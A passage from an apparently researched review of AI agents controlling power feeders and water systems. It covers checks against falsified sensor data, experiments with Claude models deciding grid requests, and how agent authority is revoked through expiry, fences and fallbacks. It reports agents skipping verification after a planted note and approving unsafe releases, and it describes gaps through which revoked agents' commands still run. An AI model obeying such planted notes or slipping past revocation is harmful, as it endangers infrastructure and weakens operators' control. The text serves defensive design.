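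Most of the over-limit requests that the repaired gate still approved would have exceeded the limit only slightly. Of the 39 requests that would have exceeded it by more than 0.5%, the gate approved 1.7% on average over repeated meter readings. But Xia had expected the remaining attacks to distort the predicted rise less than they did, and tried only a fixed set of 18 candidate attacks per request. A more inventive attacker might do better than 20%. A utility should therefore treat 3.1% as a best case and trace the origin of every number in the anchored check, including the predicted rise.

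Xia, the study's only author, tested one simulated feeder. The study used snapshots of the grid instead of following it through a day, and all the requests near the limit arose in the same part of the network. The percentages would probably differ on other feeders. The advantage of independent readings over shared ones is more likely to hold because it has a clearer physical explanation.

### Wrong records without an attacker

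Data can also be false because someone made a mistake years ago. A feeder normally has three live wires, called phases, each with its own voltage, and a small solar plant may connect to only one of them. If the records list the wrong phase, the twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire. A smart meter is a less independent check than it looks, because the utility uses the same records to tell which phase the meter is on.

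With one plant's phase mislabelled, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. The anchored check reduced this to 28%, the trial release alone to 21%, and the two together to 12%. The trial release helps because it tests how the real feeder responds, even when the records are wrong. It missed some cases because the gate often allowed only a quarter of the release to be tried, and the effect of such a small change is hard to distinguish from meter noise. The improved gate also refused 30% of safe requests in these cases. Xia counts those refusals as correct because the twin was wrong and a person needed to look at it.

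Fresh readings from the solar plants were nearly useless against the attacker, but here they worked almost as well as smart meters because they were accurate. The anchored check approved 29% of unsafe requests with the plant readings and 28% with smart meters. Whether a source counts as independent therefore depends on what has gone wrong.

The standard error tests caught cruder mistakes, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position, and no gate that used the tests approved an unsafe request in those cases. However, the ordinary gate also refused every safe request, and would have kept doing so until someone corrected the records.

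Sometimes an agent makes an error even though the measurements are correct. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated a rural network run by a forecasting agent, an estimating agent and a dispatch agent. In the worst case, no measurement was faulty, but the dispatch agent made a unit or scale error and the highest voltage reached 1.067. The paper's verifier, which compared the agents' claims with the measurements and a grid model, kept the voltage at 1.043 in the same situation.

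That check relied on genuine measurements and performed poorly without them. An error in the forecast for a single point leaves almost no trace in the measurements taken at the same time, and the verifier flagged only 27% of the forecasting agent's own mistakes about demand. A rival method that compared five forecasters trained on the same data flagged 19%, because the forecasters tended to make the same errors.

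### Claude models as the deciding agent

The gate tests did not depend on who made the request. Xia then had language-model agents decide on requests, using three Claude models from Anthropic: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each agent could look at the estimate, ask the twin to predict a release, read up to twelve smart meters and make one trial release. Every tool labelled its output with the source of the data. The agent could approve the request in full or in part, reject it, or refer it to a person. At first, its decision went to the simulated grid without passing through a gate.

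The agents did not fail in the same way as the ordinary gate, although Xia had predicted that they would, since their tools showed them the same false estimate. They read smart meters in 89% to 100% of episodes without being told to. When the data were false, they noticed that the readings were higher than the estimate, and they reduced, rejected or referred the requests. None of their 174 decisions on unsafe requests under false data caused a violation, whereas a simple script that trusted the estimate caused one every time. Those decisions cover only 29 requests, which three models each faced under two kinds of attack, so the evidence is weaker than 174 independent decisions would provide.

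The agents were also cautious when the data were true and the requests were safe. They released 68% to 76% of the power requested, compared with 96% for the trusting script behind the improved gate.

Agents in other experiments were much less sceptical. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models whose tools sometimes returned plausible but false results. The models adopted the false result 68% of the time when it came from a web search, and sometimes passed it on even after stating the correct answer in their reasoning. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents could do worse with persistently misleading tools than with no tool evidence. Xia's agents had labelled sources and a second instrument to consult, which may explain much of the difference, since an agent that sees only one voltage figure has nothing to compare it with.

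Their good habit was also easy to disturb. Xia added a note, apparently from the company that managed the solar plants, saying that verification was not required. The models then failed in three of 87 decisions. Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the plants making the request and none where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none.

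A filter might catch such a note because it contains an instruction, but false voltage readings contain none. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) similarly argues that when agents investigate cyberattacks, defences against planted instructions do not protect them from a tool that silently supplies wrong data.

With a mislabelled phase and no note, the agents caused five violations in 69 decisions on unsafe requests. Writing the checking rules into their instructions did not help. They then caused seven violations, though chance could easily explain the difference. Rules simple enough to write in a prompt are cruder than the statistical tests in the improved gate. When Xia applied that gate to the decisions the agents had made without written rules, it prevented seven of their eight violations across all the attacks and mislabelled phases.

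### Voluntary and compulsory checking

In a further trial, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the improved gate as a tool they could call. In the voluntary version, the simulated grid carried out whatever the agent decided. In the compulsory version, it carried out an approval only if the checker had issued a token for exactly those export limits. For comparison, Xia ran one script that approved only releases the checker had passed and another that never called the checker.

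| Deciding agent | Violations when checking was voluntary | Violations when it was compulsory | Safe power released: voluntary → compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 | 77% → 72% |
| Sonnet | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 | 81% → 79% |
| Script that approved only checked releases | 11 of 164 | 11 of 164 | 77% → 77% |
| Script that never called the checker | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 | 97% → 0% |

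Making the check compulsory did not reduce violations by either Claude model, and the small increases are within what chance would produce. The last row shows why this result does not make enforcement pointless.

A violation can come about in two ways. An agent may skip the check and approve something unsafe, or the check itself may pass something unsafe. The overall rate is

(share of requests unchecked × violation rate without a check) + (share checked × violation rate with a check).

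Making the checker compulsory can prevent only the violations that come from skipping it. The Claude models had none of these even when the checker was optional. Haiku used it in 93% of those episodes and Sonnet in all of them, and the few approvals they gave without a matching token did no harm. Apart from one tiny overshoot during the checker's own trial release, every violation followed an approval that the checker had passed, nearly always because a phase was mislabelled. For the script that never called the checker, compulsion cut violations from 72 to none.

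Enforcement made the careless script harmless but not useful, since the script never obtained a token and so released no safe power either. A utility cannot be sure whether its agent will be careful or careless next year, after a software update or a switch to a cheaper model, and the note about verification had already stopped Haiku from checking some requests. The Claude models released two to five percentage points less safe power under enforcement, a loss that is small compared with that risk and may have been due to chance.

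Reducing violations among agents that already check would require a better checker. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which agents called a verification tool that tested only whether the timing of events was consistent. When the tool approved, the agents reported full confidence in a physically impossible claim.

Compulsory checking helped more in *When Tools Lie* (2026), where agents solved mathematics problems with a tool that sometimes returned a wrong value. Agents that did no checking lost the most accuracy, and making them review their work substantially reduced the loss. But at most one tool result in each trial was false, so an agent could find the error by repeating the calculation. A solar plant under an attacker's control would return the same false reading to a repeated request.

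### Similar tests in process plants and water systems

Nobody appears to have replicated Xia's study yet. The closest test in a process plant is *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), which simulated a chemical plant that makes acetone and had language-model agents respond to faults. It compared five setups: no check, a second call to the same model as a judge, a digital twin, fixed rules about evidence and authority, and those rules combined with a twin. In 18 of the 20 fault scenarios, the plant stopped if no agent intervened.

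When GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly, the plant stopped in nine scenarios without a check, eleven with the judge, and five with either the twin or the fixed rules. The judge had the same kind of evidence as the agent and ran on the same model, so its poor result is consistent with a shared-evidence failure. This support is weak because each combination ran only once per scenario, and the judge made no difference to the number of stops with two other models.

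One of the faults made a pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low, which is close to Xia's question. The false reading misled the plant's ordinary controllers, but the automatic safety shutdowns and the digital twin used the true pressure. The experiment therefore did not test whether a twin would approve a dangerous action if it also had the false reading. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that they have not evaluated errors in the estimated state of the plant, but they plan to.

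In *From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents also ran sewer pumps in simulation, using public weather warnings and readings from 13 points in the sewer network. Over ten real rainfall events, the agents cut flooding and overflow by 69% to 91% compared with the existing pump rules. To test robustness, the researchers reworded the agents' instructions and measured how much the results varied. This test doesn't show how the agents would respond to a false water level or a forged storm warning.

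*HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell why an alarm had gone off in a simulated drinking-water network. The possible causes were a cyberattack, a physical fault, a harmless change in operation or a broken sensor. The paper defines a cyberattack as hidden manipulation that independent, physically related measurements contradict, or as equipment running against its control logic. This definition would exclude an attack in which all the false readings agreed with one another and the equipment appeared to follow its logic. The study does not test a gate, because the system sorts alarms and does not approve commands.

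It does show where a water utility might find independent evidence. A tank's level should change in line with its inflow meter, and a pump reported as running should produce a flow. The tank in the earlier example needed 280 cubic metres at 18:00. A gate that relied on a falsified level reading of 290 would let an agent keep the pumps running slowly. An anchored check would block this if a separate gauge showed 240 and the attacker could not alter that gauge too.

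## Whether authority can be withdrawn while the plant is running

When a separate gauge contradicts the agent's reading, a gate can block one bad order, but the agent keeps its permissions and can try again. Revocation takes those permissions away, and it has to work while the plant is running.

It takes five steps. The operator or the control software must detect the fault, decide to act, reach every agent that received authority along the chain, stop the commands already under way, and hand the equipment to a fallback controller. A fallback controller is a simple, tested controller that takes over when an agent loses its authority or its connection. If the steps happen one after another, revocation prevents the damage only if

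detection + decision + reaching delegates + stopping commands + handover ≤ time until the damage.

### Detecting the fault and deciding to act

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists events that should trigger revocation. The operator's software can detect some of them immediately, such as a finished task, a removed tool or a new version of the model. Others take time to discover, such as a leaked credential, a corrupted memory or an unusual pattern of calls. If both the agent and the gate have accepted false data, the first sign may be a customer's equipment tripping, and no later step can make up for that delay.

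The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This saves the minutes a person would need to respond, but an attacker could then remove a healthy agent by making it look faulty. Reid and colleagues want human reviewers to be able to stop an agent, revoke its tools or force manual control, as well as approve or refuse its actions. On the solar feeder, software could suspend the fleet agent within seconds, for example if its trust score dropped, and a person could decide later whether to restore it. This works only if the feeder is safe without the agent in the meantime.

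### Permissions checked only at the start

Revoking a permission has no effect on software that never checks it again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call the result a stale "allow" decision. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on stored approvals, so an attacker who has taken over one of its components can use account functions that should require a new check each time.

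Suppose a gateway on the feeder checks the fleet agent's credential when the agent logs in at 08:00. The utility revokes the credential at 11:00, but the session stays open, so the gateway keeps accepting export limits until the agent logs out in the evening.

The agencies' remedy is a central service that checks identity and authority for every request. This has two weaknesses in a plant. A single command such as "keep filling until 18:00" passes one check and then runs for hours, so Reid and colleagues say a revocation during a long task must interrupt the agents. The gateway may also lose contact with the central service. It must then either refuse every command or rely on the last answer it received, which may be out of date.

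### Reaching every delegate

An orphaned agent is one that keeps running after its supervisor has stopped. If the planning agent crashes after starting three delegates, one of them might go on raising exports towards a target that nobody is updating. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which a supervisor that is shutting down tells its sub-agents to stop as well. They also suggest limiting how long each agent can run and how many sub-agents can run at once.

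Recursive shutdown depends on the supervisor sending the signal, which a crashed or compromised supervisor may not do. The operator therefore needs a list of delegates kept outside the supervisor's control. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry of agents, which organisations regularly compare with the agents that are running. Any agent missing from the registry gets no access.

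It is also easy to stop the wrong agents. Suppose two feeder agents, A and B, both give orders to the same fleet agent, and the utility withdraws only A's right to do so. Revoking everything below A would also stop the fleet agent's work for B. Conversely, a revocation that covers only the utility's own systems would miss any delegates at the aggregator. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct set of agents to revoke as

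agents reachable before the withdrawal − agents still reachable after it,

where "reachable" means that an unbroken chain of valid delegations connects the agent to an original source of authority. The fleet agent stays because it is still reachable through B.

A test of the rule replayed 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building teams of agents. In 13 of these, some agents had more than one delegator. Revoking everything below the withdrawn link would have removed a healthy shared agent in 320 replayed cases, and the rule kept the agent in all 320. The replays came from ordinary software, so they don't show how often a utility would face this problem.

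If the utility withdraws A's and B's delegations at the same moment, its software has to process the two withdrawals together. If it processes them separately, each check will show the other delegation intact, and the fleet agent will keep running. The rule is also wrong when the fleet agent itself is compromised, because the utility would then want to revoke all of the agent's authority, whoever granted it. Liu and colleagues do not solve the problem of delayed or blocked revocation messages.

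### Commands already under way

Stopping an agent does not necessarily stop what it has started. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in common agent software:

| Software | What an operator can stop | Actions already under way |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, a protocol for communication between agents | One task at a time | It tries to cancel them, without a guarantee |
| Microsoft's AutoGen | A run, or the whole runtime | Some tools stop; others finish |
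| CrewAI | Nothing directly; time and step limits apply | No control for cancelling them |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | A run, at once or after the current turn | Some tools stop at their next pause; others continue |

Several of these can restore the agents to an earlier state, but not the plant. CrewAI's replay function runs every later task again, which on a feeder could mean sending the same commands twice.

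*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an operator can be misled. The operator cancels a task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. All three steps succeed, but another worker later carries out a message that the agent had already sent to a queue elsewhere. On the feeder, that queue could be in the inverter manufacturer's cloud service.

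One proposed solution adds a "fence" to each service that carries out commands, which refuses anything that relies on the withdrawn authority. In a small software test, an action scheduled earlier still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the authority at its source. The action did not take effect in the two runs that also used a fence. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) likewise favours a gate outside the agent software, because operators can add one to existing systems without rebuilding them.

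Even with fences, the operator needs to know when revocation is complete. The utility's server might report an empty outbox just before it sends a command, and the manufacturer's cloud might report an empty inbox just before the command arrives. Both reports would be true even though a command was still on its way. Zhu and Wang therefore match every message sent with a record of what happened to it, and give the result as "indeterminate" if a record is missing. They prove that no observer can reliably certify a service that reveals nothing about its pending work and cannot block it. Their certificate covers only authority, not whether a valve has finished moving.

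*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that an agent whose request times out may try again in a different form. If a request for 400 extra kilowatts went through without a reply, the agent might send two more requests for 200 each, and the feeder would receive 800 extra kilowatts instead of 400. The operator should read the actual export limits before anyone sends a replacement order.

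### A revocation message that does not arrive

If the network fails, the message revoking an agent's permission may never reach the gateway. Setting permissions to expire limits the damage because they end even if no message arrives. But if the agent has opened a valve, the gateway must also close it when the permission expires, because refusing new commands would leave it open.

Suppose an agent fills a water tank, and a central service keeps renewing its permission. The agent wrongly opens the inlet valve, and the tank will overflow 240 seconds later. The service takes 40 seconds to detect the error and stop renewing the permission, and the valve takes 20 seconds to close. If a cancellation got through immediately, the valve would be closed after 60 seconds. If nobody can cancel the permission early, the worst case is that the service renewed it just before detecting the error, so that

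40 + lifetime of permission + 20 ≤ 240.

The permission must therefore expire within 180 seconds.

A 60-second permission is safer against this error, because the gateway would close the valve within 120 seconds. But a 90-second network outage would then remove a healthy agent's control, which could also cause harm. The agent may have opened the valve to fill the tank and planned to close it when the tank was full. If the gateway held the last setting instead of closing the valve, the agent could no longer prevent an overflow.

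For a healthy agent to keep its permission through an outage, the permission must last at least as long as the outage plus the interval between renewals. With a 90-second outage and renewals every 30 seconds, that is 120 seconds, so any lifetime between 120 and 180 seconds would meet both requirements. If a person needed another 60 seconds to decide, the upper limit would fall to 120 seconds, which would then be the only lifetime that worked. A three-minute outage would require 210 seconds, which is over the limit even without that delay. The utility would have to detect errors faster or rely on the fallback controller during long outages.

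Short permissions can also add up along a chain. Suppose three agents each hold a 60-second permission, and each of the first two can renew the next agent's permission while its own is valid. If the service stops renewing the first agent's permission, that agent could still renew the second's just before its own expires, and the second could do the same for the third. The third agent's permission could then last until 180 seconds after the service stopped, which is all the time available for the tank. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) prevents this by requiring every delegated permission to end no later than the one it came from, which applies the narrowing rule to time. It would also require each delegation record to include the longest acceptable delay in revoking that delegation.

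Setting permissions to expire does not detect a compromised agent. If the central service keeps renewing the agent's permission because nobody has noticed a problem, a 60-second permission is no safer than a permanent one.

### When switching off is unsafe

When an agent loses its authority, turning off the equipment it controlled is often wrong, because a town still needs water and a reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. The main choices are to hold the last setting, move to a preset value or use local automatic control, which adjusts the equipment according to nearby sensors.

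Suppose a feeder's highest voltage is 1.045 when the fleet agent loses its authority. Soon afterwards the factory shuts down, which raises the voltage by 0.020. The preset export limits would lower it by 0.025. In a separate example, a tank holds 320 cubic metres and must not fall below 200, and the town uses 60 an hour.

| Fallback | Solar feeder | Water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setting | Voltage rises to 1.065, over the limit of 1.050 | Overflows if the valve was left open |
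| Move to a preset value | Voltage stays at 1.040, but solar power goes to waste | With the valve closed, reaches its minimum after two hours |
| Local automatic control | Inverters cut exports as the voltage they measure rises | A level switch opens and closes the valve |

Holding the last setting causes the least disturbance and suits a short outage in steady conditions. After a compromise, though, it preserves whatever the attacker set. The gateway may not be able to tell an outage from a compromise, since it stops receiving renewals in both cases. A sensible approach is to hold the setting only for as long as even the worst possible setting would be harmless, then switch to another fallback.

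A preset value is predictable and easy to test, but it is safe only in the conditions its designer planned for. Low export limits work at noon on a sunny day, but not when a storm has cut off a section of the feeder from the main grid. If all 26 solar systems moved to the preset at once, the sudden drop in output could also disturb the grid, so they should reduce their output gradually.

Local automatic control is usually the best replacement for the agent when conditions can change. Many solar inverters can already reduce their output when the voltage at their terminals rises, without a message from a control room. This control can't coordinate the feeder as a whole, so plants at the far end may lose more output than necessary. It also needs working sensors, and settings that the agent could not change while it had authority. Otherwise, a compromised agent could sabotage the control before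 it takes over.

Returning control to the agent needs as much care as withdrawing it. In *Nexus* (2026), researchers replaced the credentials of Android devices while a command was waiting for each one. None of the six commands ran while the credentials were invalid, but all six ran after the researchers reconnected the devices. Running delayed commands is useful on a phone, but a valve command sent before an outage could be dangerous after it. The gateway should discard an agent's waiting commands when it revokes the agent's authority, and the agent should read the plant's current state before sending new ones.

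### Isolation for weeks or months

Governments now expect utilities to prepare for much longer interruptions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to be able to isolate vital operational technology from other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. CISA launched its own CI Fortify initiative in May 2026 and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, told operators to assume that in a conflict, outside connections will be unreliable and attackers will have some access to their control networks.

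JP Castellanos, who works for a security company, writes in POWER that the aim is to keep supplying essential services and "not to power down defensively". He says operators should work out which substations can run as islands, separated from the rest of the grid, and what staff can do by hand if the central control system fails. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid is a reason to practise this. *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos, 2026) describes how the attackers disconnected several substations remotely and left operators unable to monitor, control or restore the system.

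The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* notes that cloud-hosted tools and remote monitoring may be unavailable during isolation. An agent that depends on a language model in the cloud would stop working, and its permissions would expire soon afterwards. The fallback would then have to run the plant for three months instead of a few minutes. Closing the tank's valve would be useless for that long because it protects the tank for only two hours, but a level switch could work for as long as the town had water and power.

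Revocation may also depend on outside services. WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, from the water industry's security information centre, highlights control systems' reliance on shared directories and time synchronisation. A gateway may need a directory to identify agents and an accurate clock to enforce expiry times. If its clock loses one second a day, after 90 days of isolation the gateway could accept a permission for 90 seconds after it expires. WaterISAC advises its members to remove such dependencies, test their isolation plans in stages and keep a paper copy.

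### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured how long revocation takes in a team of AI agents running a simulated plant, or what happens when such a team loses its supervisor or its communications partway through a run. The closest work tests other failures. *SIGMA* (2026) simulated a traffic controller whose language model sometimes failed, leaving a simpler version of the controller to take over. Performance worsened as failures became more frequent, but traffic control continued. However, the model either worked or failed for an entire episode, so the results do not show what happens at the moment of handover.

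*An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) describes agents that reconnect customers after a power cut. If the deciding agent gives an invalid answer or none at all, fixed software picks the plan with the best score, which rises with restored load and falls with voltage and line violations. The chosen action must still pass a power-flow check. This is a sound fallback for a model that stops answering, but it was not tested as a way to take authority from an agent that was still sending valid commands.

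A proper test would put a planning agent, a feeder agent and several fleet agents on a simulated feeder, with real delays between them. Partway through a run, the researchers would do one of the following:

- compromise a fleet agent and revoke its authority;
- stop the planning agent while its delegates are still working;
- cut communications for 30, 90 or 300 seconds;
- delay or block the revocation message while a command is waiting in a queue.

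They would time each of the five steps from the start of the fault, because timing from detection would leave out the delay before it, which may be the longest. They would also record the last command the equipment accepted from each revoked agent, the highest voltage, the power lost by customers, and how often a healthy agent lost its authority. Repeating the runs with different permission lifetimes and each kind of fallback would show which combinations kept the feeder within its limits. They would then compare the results with those from a feeder that used only local automatic control, to see whether the agents were worth the added risk.

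Reid and colleagues already recommend part of this for agent systems in general. They suggest making sub-agents unavailable, delaying replies and corrupting intermediate results, then measuring whether the whole system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. Stormbreaker, the US Department of Energy's testbed, would be a natural place to try these tests on a power network.
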